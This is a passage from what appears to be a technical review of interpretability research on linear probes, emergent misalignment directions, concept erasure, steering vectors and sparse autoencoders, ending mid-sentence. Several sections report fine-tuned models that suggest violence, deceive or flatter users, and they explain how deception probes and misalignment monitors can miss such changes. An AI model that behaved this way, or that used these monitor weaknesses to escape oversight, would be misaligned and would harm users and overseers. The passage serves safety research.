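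This also complicates the claim that the failure on negation depends on a model's ability. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and counted a topic as a success if the AUROC on negated statements was above 0.5. The probes succeeded on no topics for Llama 2 7B, four for Llama 3.1 8B and all six for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. But the study used only one layer per model. For the 8B model it was around layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions evenly balanced, so a deeper layer might have given a better result. Bao and colleagues did rule out that the probes create a truth direction from nothing, since AUROCs fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58 in a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with random weights.

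Even in later layers, probes didn't transfer to every task. At layer 25, a probe trained on single sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on statements about cities. But a probe trained on statements about how many of two listed cities are in a given country scored only 0.57 on the same kind of statement about five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the model did hold information about whether those statements were true, but the first probe's direction missed it.

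Instructions also changed the truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact, the direction became almost perpendicular to the one they had found without the question. Different wordings of the question gave similar directions. Adding a question also helped some probes transfer. Those trained on two-step sums did poorly on city facts without a question but reached 0.96 with one. Anyone who uses such a probe to monitor a model, for example for deception, has to consider how the prompts in use differ from those in training.

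Vicidomini offers another, weaker argument that truth occupies extra dimensions. On 45 pairs of well-known facts, the main direction of difference between true and false statements had an AUROC of 0.938, against 0.989 for a full linear probe. On a mixture of two larger datasets, the scores were 0.638 and 0.841. Vicidomini takes the wider gap as a sign that truth occupies more dimensions there, but a linear probe also uses a single direction. The gap shows that the direction of largest difference between two groups of activations need not be the best one for telling them apart.

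### Misalignment after narrow training

*Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. In *emergent misalignment*, fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example makes the model misbehave on unrelated questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Betley and colleagues discovered the effect when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code. The model then suggested violence as a way to make quick cash.

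Soligo and colleagues (2025) reported that models fine-tuned on different bad datasets converged on almost the same misalignment direction. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reported that most of the cosine similarities were above 0.8. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also suggested a common cause. The most effective SAE latent for steering GPT-4o towards misalignment fired most strongly on quotes from morally questionable characters.

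Li and colleagues argue that the directions converge only when the training data have a similar format. They compared fine-tunes of the same starting model:

| Starting model | Fine-tuning data compared | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Risky financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
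| Qwen2.5 32B | Bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Bad medical advice and the same advice rewritten as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Bad medical advice and aesthetic tastes rewritten as code | −0.12 |

The rewritten datasets change the format but keep the content, which helps separate the effects of the two. Medical advice and opinions about music gave similar directions when both were written as ordinary chat, but not when the opinions were written as code.

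Li and colleagues also removed directions from the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. Removing the direction found in that model reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the one found in the insecure-code model raised them to 15.3%. They didn't compare this with removing a random direction, so some of the rise could come from general disruption. Still, if the two models shared a direction, removing it should have lowered the rate.

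The common structure may have more than one dimension. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed the same answers twice, once after a description of a reckless speaker and once after that of a careful one. The differences between the two runs gave a four-dimensional *subspace* (all the mixtures of four directions) for each of four domains, including code. The average overlap between these subspaces was 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with less than 0.001 by chance.

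Nadaf then blocked the subspace throughout fine-tuning, and misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Blocking a random subspace of the same size made no difference. Adding the subspace's directions to the original model produced misaligned answers without any fine-tuning, up to 45.4% of the time. This is strong causal evidence, but only for one model. Blocking the subspace also prevented the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the evidence doesn't isolate what makes the behaviour spread.

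Nadaf also examined three models that other researchers had fine-tuned on medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. They shared a direction, with a similarity of 0.90 against 0.11 by chance. All three datasets consist of advice, for which Li and colleagues also found high similarity. Both results could hold if advice and code push a model in different directions within the same subspace. Measuring how much of a code-trained model's direction lies inside that subspace would test this.

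Advice-trained models also share some of the parts that produce the direction. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B separately on the same three kinds of advice and studied its attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between positions in a text. Three of the five heads that contributed most to the misalignment direction were the same in all three models. Restoring the original outputs of the top five heads in the finance model reduced misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5%, compared with 55.3% when random heads in the same layers were restored. The effect was smaller in the medical model, where the rate fell from 38.9% to 22.9%, compared with 33.5% for random heads. These rates come from only nine prompts.

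### Transfer between model families

Directions from one model family can't be applied directly to another, because the activations have different numbers of dimensions and different layouts. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) fitted linear maps between the activations of four small models from different families, each fine-tuned on insecure code. Syed measured *code spillover*, the number of replies to ordinary questions that contained code. Code spillover is a side effect of the training rather than a direct measure of harmful behaviour.

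Subtracting a model's own direction reduced spillover by 21 to 51 replies out of 115. In three of the four models, random and perpendicular vectors of the same length did much less, so the direction mattered. Six of the twelve transfers between families also reduced spillover, by 13 to 46 replies, but random or perpendicular vectors had comparable effects in those cases. The transfers may therefore only show that the receiving model was easy to disturb. Without these controls, they would have looked like good evidence for a misalignment direction common to all four families.

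Syed also fine-tuned one model on secure code and found no separation at all between its activations and the original model's. This suggests the direction reflects the insecure content. However, an effect of exactly zero is surprising for any fine-tuning, so the control is worth repeating.

Domingues and colleagues measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), across eight models and thirteen fine-tuning datasets. Fine-tuned models with nearly equal overall rates of misalignment often differed greatly in how they misbehaved. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misalignment was highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data, so a direction found in one fine-tuned model may partly reflect those properties.

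Some harmful generalisation is also much narrower. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models on advice that was appropriate in its context, such as keeping or sharing research data. Qwen3 8B's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.2% to 15.3% on questions about private data, but reached only 0.5% on the standard questions for emergent misalignment. A monitor for a broad misalignment direction could easily miss such a narrow change.

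### One control, several representations

A single control direction can coexist with several representations. Suppose a model refuses whenever $w \cdot h$ is above some threshold, where $h$ is the activation and $w$ is the direction along which later layers read it. Adding any vector $v$ with a positive $w \cdot v$ then pushes the model towards refusal, whatever $v$ does to the other dimensions. Those dimensions can encode the reason for the refusal, as $a$ and $b$ did in the earlier example. This fits the findings of Joad and colleagues, whose directions had similar effects on whether the model refused but different effects on how it refused.

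Different methods can produce different vectors even for the same kind of refusal. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares a difference in means with a probe direction, both meant to separate refusals from wrong answers. The first had 96% of its length in the plane where the activations varied most, and the second had only 47%. Their effects on the model's behaviour were indistinguishable, so similar steering effects can't show how many representations there are.

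Removing a direction is a harder test of whether a single direction controls refusal. If every refusal depended on the same $w$, removing $w$ should stop them all, whatever the reason for refusing. Removing the safety directions found by Wang and colleagues suppressed refusals of harmful requests but had little effect on refusals the model was instructed to make. Either those directions captured only part of $w$, or the model has more than one mechanism that triggers refusal.

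## Can we count the directions that carry a concept?

One way to count the directions that carry a concept is to remove them one after another until no probe can find the concept. For gender in word vectors, one method removed directions for 35 rounds, while another got the same result on the same vectors in a single step. In work on steering, infinitely many vectors are supposed to have the same effect on a model.

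### Thirty-five rounds or one

*Iterative nullspace projection* (INLP) repeats two steps. A researcher trains a linear probe for the concept, then deletes the part of every activation that lies along the probe's direction. If $w$ is that direction, with length 1, the deletion is

$$h \leftarrow h - (w\cdot h)\,w$$

The old probe now gives every input the same score, so the next probe has to use a direction perpendicular to the old probe's. The loop ends when a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.

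Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, ran this loop on GloVe vectors, a widely used set of word embeddings. They labelled 7,500 words as male-biased, 7,500 as female-biased and 7,500 as neutral. At first a linear probe separated the two genders perfectly, but after 35 rounds its accuracy was 49.3%. They concluded that gender occupies "dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions". The number of rounds can differ from the number of directions because a probe for three classes can use up to three directions at once. Removing ten hand-picked directions, each the difference between a pair of words such as "woman" and "man", worked less well, leaving the accuracy at 80.7%, compared with 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP.

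Ravfogel and colleagues, though, had labelled words as male-biased or female-biased using a single direction, the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". INLP still ran for 35 rounds to erase that distinction. The extra directions correlate with words' positions along the he-she direction across the vocabulary. For example, if words about nursing tend to lie towards "she", then a direction for medicine also predicts the label a little.

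*Mean Projection* averages the activations in each group and removes only the direction from one average to the other. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) applied it to the male-biased and female-biased words. One projection reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6%, and INLP took 14 rounds to get that low. With the neutral words as a third class, Mean Projection removes two directions, and INLP took 12 rounds to match it.

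INLP's later rounds seem to have improved the word vectors by reducing their dimensions rather than by removing subtler traces of gender. After all 35 rounds, the vectors' correlation with human judgements of word similarity had risen from 0.373 to 0.489. Most of this rise came when the probe's accuracy was already close to chance. Haghighatkhah and colleagues also got an average correlation of 0.478 from one Mean Projection followed by 34 projections along random directions, and INLP's score was well within the range of these random runs.

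Both methods stop only linear probes from recovering gender. A small neural network could still recover it with 85.0% accuracy after 35 rounds of INLP and 81.6% after Mean Projection.

### Why a probe's direction is a poor unit

An example with two-number activations shows where INLP's extra directions come from. Suppose two equally common classes have average activations of (½, 0) and (−½, 0), so the averages differ by $\delta = (1, 0)$. Within each class, both numbers are normally distributed with variance 1, and their covariance is 0.8. The second number has the same distribution in both classes, so a probe can't use it alone to tell the classes apart. But the noise in the two numbers mostly rises and falls together, so a probe can cancel much of the noise in the first number by subtracting 0.8 times the second.

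The best linear probe does exactly this. For classes of this kind its direction is $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the noise:

$$\Sigma^{-1}\delta = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.8\\ -0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ 0\end{pmatrix} \propto (1,\,-0.8)$$

Its AUROC is about 0.88, against 0.76 for the first number alone. INLP deletes the direction (1, −0.8), which leaves the perpendicular direction (0.8, 1). The classes still differ along (0.8, 1), because INLP deleted the best direction for reading the difference, while the difference itself lies along (1, 0). A second probe reaches an AUROC of about 0.63. Deleting its direction too removes the rest of the plane, so INLP counts two directions for a difference that lies along one.

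Mean Projection deletes (1, 0) and keeps the second number, which contains no information about the class. LEACE, the erasure method that meets the linear standard with the smallest average change, uses both directions. It reads along $w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$ and subtracts along $\delta$:

$$h' = h - \frac{w\cdot(h-\mu)}{w\cdot\delta}\,\delta$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all the activations. The method computes $\Sigma$ from all the activations together, which gives the same direction for $w$. In the example, LEACE replaces the first number with 0.8 times the second, which is the best guess at the first number without knowing the class. Mean Projection replaces it with zero, which loses more.

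| Edit | Directions removed | Best linear AUROC afterwards | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.88 | 0 |
| INLP, one round | 1 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| INLP, two rounds | 2 | 0.50 | 2.25 |
| Mean Projection | 1 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| LEACE | 1 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

*LEACE* proves that removing one direction is enough to stop linear probes from decoding any yes-or-no concept. With a convex loss, a probe's average loss over a group is at least as large as the loss at the group's average score. If the examples with and without the concept have the same average activation, every linear probe gives both groups the same average score, so replacing the probe with a constant can't increase the loss. Conversely, if the average activations differ, some linear probe has a lower loss than the best constant. Preventing linear decoding therefore requires making the two averages equal, and they differ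 along only one direction. For a concept with $k$ classes, removing $k-1$ directions is always enough.

LEACE is easier to picture in *whitened* coordinates, which stretch and rotate the activations until they vary equally in every direction. In these coordinates, $w$ and $\delta$ point the same way, and LEACE is a plain projection along that one direction. With a least-squares probe, INLP would also finish in one round in these coordinates. INLP's count therefore depends partly on the coordinates in which the network stores its activations.

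### When the count changes the conclusion

An inflated count can lead to false conclusions about what a model uses. *Amnesic probing* tests whether a model relies on a property by erasing it and measuring how much worse the model performs. *LEACE* repeats such a test on BERT, an early language model, with 18 part-of-speech tags such as noun and verb. INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left the tags partly decodable, while LEACE removed 17. The damage to word prediction was greatest at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE, so the two methods would lead to different conclusions about where BERT uses grammar.

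Random directions provide a useful control. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, erased 41 kinds of grammatical relation from BERT and compared each method with removing an equal number of random directions:

| Method | Projections | Word prediction after erasure | After the same number of random projections |
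|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Mean Projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |

The unedited model was 94.1% accurate. INLP lowered accuracy sharply, but random removal lowered it even more, which is unsurprising when BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions. The smaller edits give good evidence that the model uses grammatical relations. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also gave the correct labels back to the edited model, and accuracy recovered to about 97% after Mean Projection or LEACE but only to 87% after INLP.

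Two erasure methods can also both prevent linear decoding of a concept but damage the model by different amounts. Erasing part of speech at every layer of LLaMA 7B with LEACE raised the model's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. SAL, an older method that ignores correlations between features, raised it to 3.24. An experimenter who used only SAL would have overestimated how much the model depends on part of speech.

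### One direction, several carriers

For a yes-or-no concept, LEACE always removes one direction, or none if there was nothing to decode, so it can't be used to count the directions that carry the concept. If five separate directions carry it, the difference between the class averages is still a single vector, with a component along each of the five, and LEACE removes that vector.

The drawings with captions show what can survive. Suppose that the first number is 1 for blue ink and 0 for any other colour, and the second is 1 if the caption says "blue" and 0 if it doesn't. Half the drawings are blue, half the captions say so, and the two agree 90% of the time. Erasing the ink colour with LEACE makes the first number constant and changes the second to these values:

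| | Caption says "blue" | Caption says something else |
|---|---|---|
| Blue ink | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Other ink | 1.4 | 0.4 |

The average is 0.5 for both blue and other ink, so no linear probe for ink colour can do better than a constant. But anyone who knows the caption can always tell whether the ink is blue. Among drawings captioned "blue", for example, 0.6 means blue ink and 1.4 means another colour.

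Ravfogel and colleagues had already warned that vectors which hide gender across all professions might reveal it among nurses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, from November 2026, proves that something like this has to happen whenever a concept is correlated with a second label and the edited activations still carry that label linearly. Let $c_0$ and $c_1$ be the covariance between the edited activation and the concept within each group of the second label. Then

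$$(1-q)\,c_0 + q\,c_1 = -\,q(1-q)\,(\rho_1-\rho_0)\,(\mu_1-\mu_0)$$

where $q$ is the share of examples in group 1, $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$ are how common the concept is in each group, and $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the groups' average edited activations. If the concept is more common in one group and the groups' averages differ, the right side isn't zero, so $c_0$ and $c_1$ can't both be zero. The concept stays linearly related to the activations in at least one group.

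The practical test used 19,237 chest X-rays. The concept was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals past treatment, and the second label was a collapsed lung. After LEACE, an attacker who knew the diagnosis could still detect the tube with an AUROC of 0.771 in new images of patients with the same diagnosis. A linear attacker reached 0.606. Some of that linear signal was estimation error, because very few images show a tube without a collapsed lung. When the eraser was fitted to the images the attacker saw, linear attackers scored 0.564 and 0.530 in the two groups.

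A modified eraser that removes up to two directions, one for each diagnosis group, brought these scores to 0.502 and 0.483. So for a yes-or-no concept, checking within each of two groups can raise the count of directions from one to two, and finer groups could raise it further. Unlike LEACE, the modified eraser allows the overall correlation between tube and diagnosis to remain, but neither method prevents nonlinear probes from recovering the concept.

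### Infinitely many steering vectors?

Steering suggests a different way to count: find all the vectors that produce the same behaviour. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* argues that there are infinitely many. Adding a vector $v$ at strength $\alpha$ changes the model's output scores, one for each possible next token, by approximately

$$\Delta o \approx \alpha J v$$

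The *Jacobian* matrix $J$ contains the rate at which each output score changes with each number in the activation. If a nonzero vector $v_0$ satisfies $Jv_0 = 0$, then $J(v + \beta v_0) = Jv$ for every number $\beta$, so all the vectors $v + \beta v_0$ have the same effect to a first approximation. The vectors that $J$ maps to zero form its *null space*, which has dimension $d - \operatorname{rank}(J)$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions of the activation. A rank below $d$ is therefore enough for the proof.

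The experiments compared two steering vectors for each of five traits, including formality and truthfulness, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. One vector was the difference in mean activations between the two sides of 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. The other was the first *principal component* of the activations, the direction along which they vary most. The cosine similarities between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32. Classifiers rated how strongly the steered text showed the trait, and the two vectors' ratings differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations in every case. The paper concludes from this that successful steering can't show which direction represents a trait.

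The algebra is correct, but it depends on a null space that may not exist. A matrix must have one if it turns many numbers into fewer, as in the paper's example, which turns three into two. A language model turns a few thousand numbers into 50,000 or more output scores, so $J$ can have full rank and no null space. The paper acknowledges this and relies on *effective rank*, which ignores directions with weak effects. It reports effective ranks of 57 for Llama and 139 for Qwen. But these figures are computed from how the activations vary over 200 prompts, so they don't directly measure which changes affect the outputs. With one activation per prompt, 200 prompts can show at most 199 directions of variation in any model.

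Direct measurements of the Jacobian support a weaker claim. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) found that in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, the Jacobian's effective rank was about 436 for the last layer alone and only 6.7 for all the layers together. The model is therefore far more sensitive to some directions than to others, but a low effective rank doesn't mean that the rest have no effect. By the same formula, a matrix that multiplies one direction by 1 and another by 0.1 has an effective rank of 1.06, although it erases neither. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) computed exact Jacobians from the middle of four models to their last block. The Jacobians' singular values, which measure the sensitivity to each direction, roughly followed power laws. A power law declines gradually and never reaches zero, so any boundary between directions that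 matter and directions that don't depends on the threshold chosen.

A direction can have a function even if it barely affects the output scores directly. The last matrix in GPT-2 turns 768 numbers into 50,257 output scores, and *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found about a dozen input directions that have almost no effect on the scores through this matrix. Some neurons write almost entirely to these directions, and they affect the output through normalisation, which divides the activation by its overall size just before the matrix. Suppose an activation consists of the numbers 3, 4 and 0, and the matrix gives the third no weight. The activation's length is 5, so normalisation turns the first two numbers into 0.6 and 0.8. Raising the third number to 5 increases the length to 7.07, and the first two become 0.42 and 0.57. The ranking of the outputs stays the same, but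 their scores move closer together, so the model becomes less confident. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) reports this effect for a single neuron, and *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports it for some SAE latents, though others in the same region had almost no effect.

The null space would also have to be the same for every prompt, because the claim is that two vectors are equivalent on all of them. Yet $J$ changes with the prompt. For example, lengthening an activation just before normalisation, without changing its direction, has no effect on the output, so the activation's own direction is in the null space. This direction varies between prompts, and a fixed steering vector can't be adjusted to match each one. The paper does say that only directions shared by all the null spaces count, but its argument that many are shared assumes that every prompt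 tests the same small set of dimensions.

### What the steering experiments measured

A principal component has no sign. If $v$ is the direction of greatest variation, so is $-v$, and software picks one arbitrarily. *EasySteer* (2025), a toolkit for steering, therefore uses labelled examples to decide which way the vector should point. The non-identifiability paper describes no such step, so its cosine of −0.54 could just as well have been +0.54, and it isn't evidence that two vectors pointing in broadly opposite directions had the same effect. Without their signs, the ten cosines range from 0.08 to 0.54, while random directions in these models would typically give about 0.02, so the two methods found vectors that overlap far more than chance.

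It isn't surprising that the difference in means and the principal component also point in different directions. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) considers the ideal case in which every pair of activations differs by the same vector. The difference in means recovers that vector exactly, while the principal component follows whatever varies most in the data. That may be something other than the trait, so the principal component may not steer the trait at all.

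Comparing two steered outputs can't answer that, because two vectors with no effect would also give equal ratings. If the signs were arbitrary, some of the principal components should have pushed the trait the wrong way, and a near-zero difference in ratings would then suggest that neither vector had much effect. A convincing test would compare the ratings under each vector with those of the unsteered model, and show that both vectors moved the ratings a long way in the same direction.

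The paper does report how far the raw output scores moved from those of the unsteered model, and these changes are evidence against a large null space. For formality in Qwen, steering moved the scores by a distance of 43.7, and adding a random perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by another 40.9. Across the five traits, the perpendicular vector's effect was 85% to 105% as large as the steering vector's in Qwen and 54% to 84% as large in Llama. These percentages should have been much lower if most of the perpendicular vector had been in the null space.

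The paper instead interprets the same data as evidence of equivalence, because adding a perpendicular vector moved the scores only 0.47 to 0.73 times as far as replacing the steering vector with a random one. But geometry alone would produce a ratio like this. The distance between two perpendicular vectors of equal length is $\sqrt2$ times the length of either one, so if the model were equally sensitive to every direction, the ratio would be $1/\sqrt2$, or 0.71. Four of the five ratios for Qwen are between 0.71 and 0.73. Llama's are lower because its steering vectors have stronger effects than random ones. For formality, effects of 119 and 64 at right angles would combine to 135, and the measured distance was 137.

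A test on new kinds of prompt also gave mixed results. For truthfulness and agreeableness, adding a perpendicular vector changed the ratings by about 0.7 standard deviations on familiar prompts, well above the paper's limit of 0.2 for a negligible effect. The paper attributes this to the high variance of the classifiers' ratings for these traits. But the measure divides by the standard deviation, so higher variance should make the measured change smaller.

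A narrower version of the claim is true. If a trait rating depends on the activation only through $w \cdot h$, as in the earlier refusal example, a steering vector in 4,096 dimensions can vary freely in the 4,095 dimensions perpendicular to $w$ without changing its effect on the rating. Mutually perpendicular vectors can also all work through the one direction $w$, as with the refusal cones. For example, we can choose 4,096 of them that each have a cosine of 1/64 with $w$. Each will produce the full effect if it is 64 times as long as the vector needed along $w$, at least while the linear approximation holds. A search that doesn't limit vector length could therefore find thousands of steering directions for one mechanism.

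Researchers can measure the direction $w$ without this ambiguity by changing each number in the activation slightly and recording how the rating changes. They can also observe which changes in the activation ordinary inputs produce. The non-identifiability argument omits this evidence because it treats two vectors as equivalent whenever the outputs match. A large change along a direction in which natural inputs never move the activation may steer the model, but that direction is unlikely to be how the model represents the trait.

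## Why does a sparse autoencoder divide one concept among several latents?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can divide a concept among several latents even when the network stores it on a single direction. The training loss favors accurate reconstruction and low total latent activation, and a dictionary that matches human concepts often doesn't have the lowest loss. This is clearest in toy data, where each feature has exactly one direction, so any division must come from the SAE.

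### Splitting

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied an easily labelled concept, the first letter of a word. In one SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B, two latents detected words starting with "L", one firing on lower-case letters and the other on capitals.

Suppose that the activation for such a word has two numbers. The first is 1 for any word starting with "L", and the second is ½ for lower case and −½ for a capital. An SAE could use any of these dictionaries:

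| Dictionary | Squared error per word | Total strength per word |
|---|---|---|
| "L" | 0.25 | 1 |
| "L", "lower case" and "capital" | 0 | 1.5 |
| "Lower-case L" and "capital L" | 0 | 1.12 |

The loss is the error plus $\lambda$ times the strength. The two narrow latents have a lower loss than the three-latent dictionary, which has the same error but more strength. They also have a lower loss than the single broad "L" latent unless $\lambda$ is above about 2.1, but the "L" latent stops firing once $\lambda$ reaches 2. Training therefore keeps the "L" latent only if the extra latent would reduce the loss more elsewhere.

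The balance changes when several narrow features can occur at once. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider a penalty of $\lambda$ for each active latent. If an activation contains $k$ kinds of fruit, separate latents cost $k\lambda$. A single "fruit" latent costs $\lambda$ but loses the details, which adds a squared error of $\alpha^2$ for each kind. The single latent is cheaper when

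$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

In synthetic data, this formula predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 settings tested. A word can't start with both a capital and a lower-case letter, so $k$ is 1 for the "L" latents and no penalty is high enough to merge them. (Zhang and colleagues call the merger "absorption", a word that most papers use for a different effect, described below.)

Given more latents, an SAE can lower its loss by splitting a concept further. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows why. If an SAE rebuilds an activation from two latents, a new latent pointing straight at that activation would rebuild it equally well with less total strength, just as one side of a triangle is shorter than the other two together. With enough latents, the dictionary with the lowest possible loss has a separate latent for every direction in which activations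 lie, measured from the SAE's constant term. In the loss used here, another latent can lower the loss as long as some activation has a reconstruction error longer than $\lambda/2$. How finely an SAE divides a concept therefore depends on its number of latents and its sparsity penalty as well as on the network. These results describe an ideal dictionary with an unrestricted encoder, which a trained SAE only approximates.

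### Absorption

In feature absorption, a general latent remains but stops firing on cases that a more specific latent covers. Chanin and colleagues produced it with four features on perpendicular directions and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned exactly one latent for each. The researchers then made one feature, the *child*, occur only with another, the *parent*. The parent was present in 25% of inputs and the child in 5%.

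The parent's latent now fired only when the child was absent, and the child's latent pointed along the sum of the two features. Separate latents for the parent and child would have a total expected strength of 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. In the absorbed solution, the parent's latent fires at strength 1 on the 20% of inputs that have the parent without the child, and the child's latent fires at about 1.41 on 5%, for a total of about 0.27. Both solutions reconstruct every input perfectly.

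The proof in *A is for Absorption* gives 0.25 for the absorbed solution, because it lets the child's decoder vector grow longer than 1 without charging for the extra length. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, derive the penalty for vectors of length 1. If the child's latent takes over a share $\delta$ of the parent's contribution, the toy numbers give

$$\text{expected strength} = 0.20 + 0.05\left[(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}\right]$$

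This falls continuously as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1, so training can reach full absorption in small steps that each lower the loss. Jin and colleagues point out that training also favours full absorption in SAEs that limit the number of active latents, because full absorption frees a latent for use elsewhere.

Absorption makes the parent latent's encoder and decoder directions differ in a recognisable way. If $p$ and $c$ are the directions of the parent and child features, the latent's decoder direction is still $p$, but its encoder direction is $p - c$. When both features are present, the encoder's output is 1 − 1 = 0, so the latent does not activate.

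The effect doesn't require a strict hierarchy. When Chanin and colleagues let the child occur without the parent in 5% of its appearances, the parent's latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both were present. Varying the parent's strength also produced partial absorption. In that test, the parent's latent fired at 0.22 when both features had strength 1, and not at all when the parent's strength fell to 0.75.

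Dorrell proves more generally that in an optimal dictionary, no latent fires only while another is active. For example, such a dictionary can't contain both a "labrador" latent and a "dog" latent that fires on every dog. Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of latents in an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small and found no violations on the kind of text used in training. Violations appeared when the same SAE was run on French and German Wikipedia or on computer code. The absence of nested latents in an SAE is therefore not evidence that the network itself lacks a hierarchy.

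### The word "short"

Chanin and colleagues found a clear case of absorption in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. One latent seemed to detect words starting with "S", with an F1 score of 0.81 out of 1. (F1 combines *precision*, the share of firings that are correct, with *recall*, the share of true cases that the latent detects.) But the latent didn't fire on "short", although a linear probe could recover the first letter from the activation and the model could name that letter. Instead, another latent fired that responded to variants of the word "short".

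The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for "S", about a fifth of the general latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe direction.

The experimenters ran two ablation tests to check whether the model used this contribution. The prompts listed a few words with their first letters and then asked for the first letter of "short". The experimenters measured the model's score for "S" minus its average score for the other letters. Zeroing the "short" latent changed this difference much more than zeroing any other latent. They then removed the probe direction from the latent's decoder vector and repeated the test, and the effect almost disappeared. The model was therefore using the latent's "starts with S" component, not just other information the latent carried about the word.

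### Measuring absorption

To measure absorption more widely, Chanin and colleagues first identify the main latents for each letter. They train a classifier on the best $k$ latents and increase $k$ one at a time. If an extra latent improves F1 by more than 0.03, they count it as part of a split. They then collect words on which the probe is correct but none of the main latents is active, and estimate the effect of deleting each active latent.

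A word counts as a case of absorption if the latent with the largest ablation effect has a cosine similarity with the probe above 0.025 and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0. The absorption rate is the number of such words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. In a model with 2,304 dimensions, about one random direction in nine would pass the cosine condition, so most of the evidence comes from the ablation.

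Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma 2 2B and others for small Qwen and Llama models. It was more common in larger and sparser SAEs. No SAE latent matched the probe's F1, and changing the sparsity mostly traded precision for recall. Latents in sparser SAEs had high precision and low recall, and those in less sparse SAEs had the reverse.

The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it leaves out cases where the main latent fires weakly or several latents share its role. It also fails after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, where the model has already copied the first letter to another position in the text. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a version without ablation that compares each latent's contribution along the probe direction with the activation's full projection onto that direction.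 This version also scores partial absorption and can work at any layer, but it doesn't test whether the model uses the contribution.

### Composition

Composition combines features that have no hierarchical relationship. In the coloured-shapes example from Leask and colleagues, replacing six latents for individual colours and shapes with nine for colour-shape pairs lowers the total strength per drawing from 2 to about 1.41. This cuts the penalty by 29%, although colour and shape are independent and the combined latents add no information.

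The number of combined latents needed rises quickly with the number of options. Representing ten colours and ten shapes takes 20 basic latents or 100 combined ones, so composition is more likely in large SAEs. Training may also stop at the basic latents even when the SAE has room for combined ones. Dorrell finds that sparse, independent features can be stable under small changes to the dictionary, although a sufficiently large dictionary of combined latents would have a lower loss.

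Combined latents share parts, so their directions overlap. "Blue square" and "blue circle" have a cosine similarity of 0.5, while the basic latents are all perpendicular. Researchers therefore measure composition by finding each latent's highest cosine similarity with any other and averaging the results. (Leask and colleagues also take latents apart with a second SAE.)

### Hedging

Small SAEs are less prone to absorption and composition, but their latents can mix separate features. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained an SAE with a single latent on two perpendicular features, again with a parent in 25% of inputs and a child in 5%. Ideally, the latent would represent only the parent, but it also had a child component about a quarter as large as its parent component.

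The reconstruction error explains this. A latent along the parent direction rebuilds the parent perfectly and misses the child in 5% of inputs, for an expected squared error of 0.05. If we ignore the SAE's constant term, the error of a single latent with direction $w$ is lowest when $w$ is the leading eigenvector of

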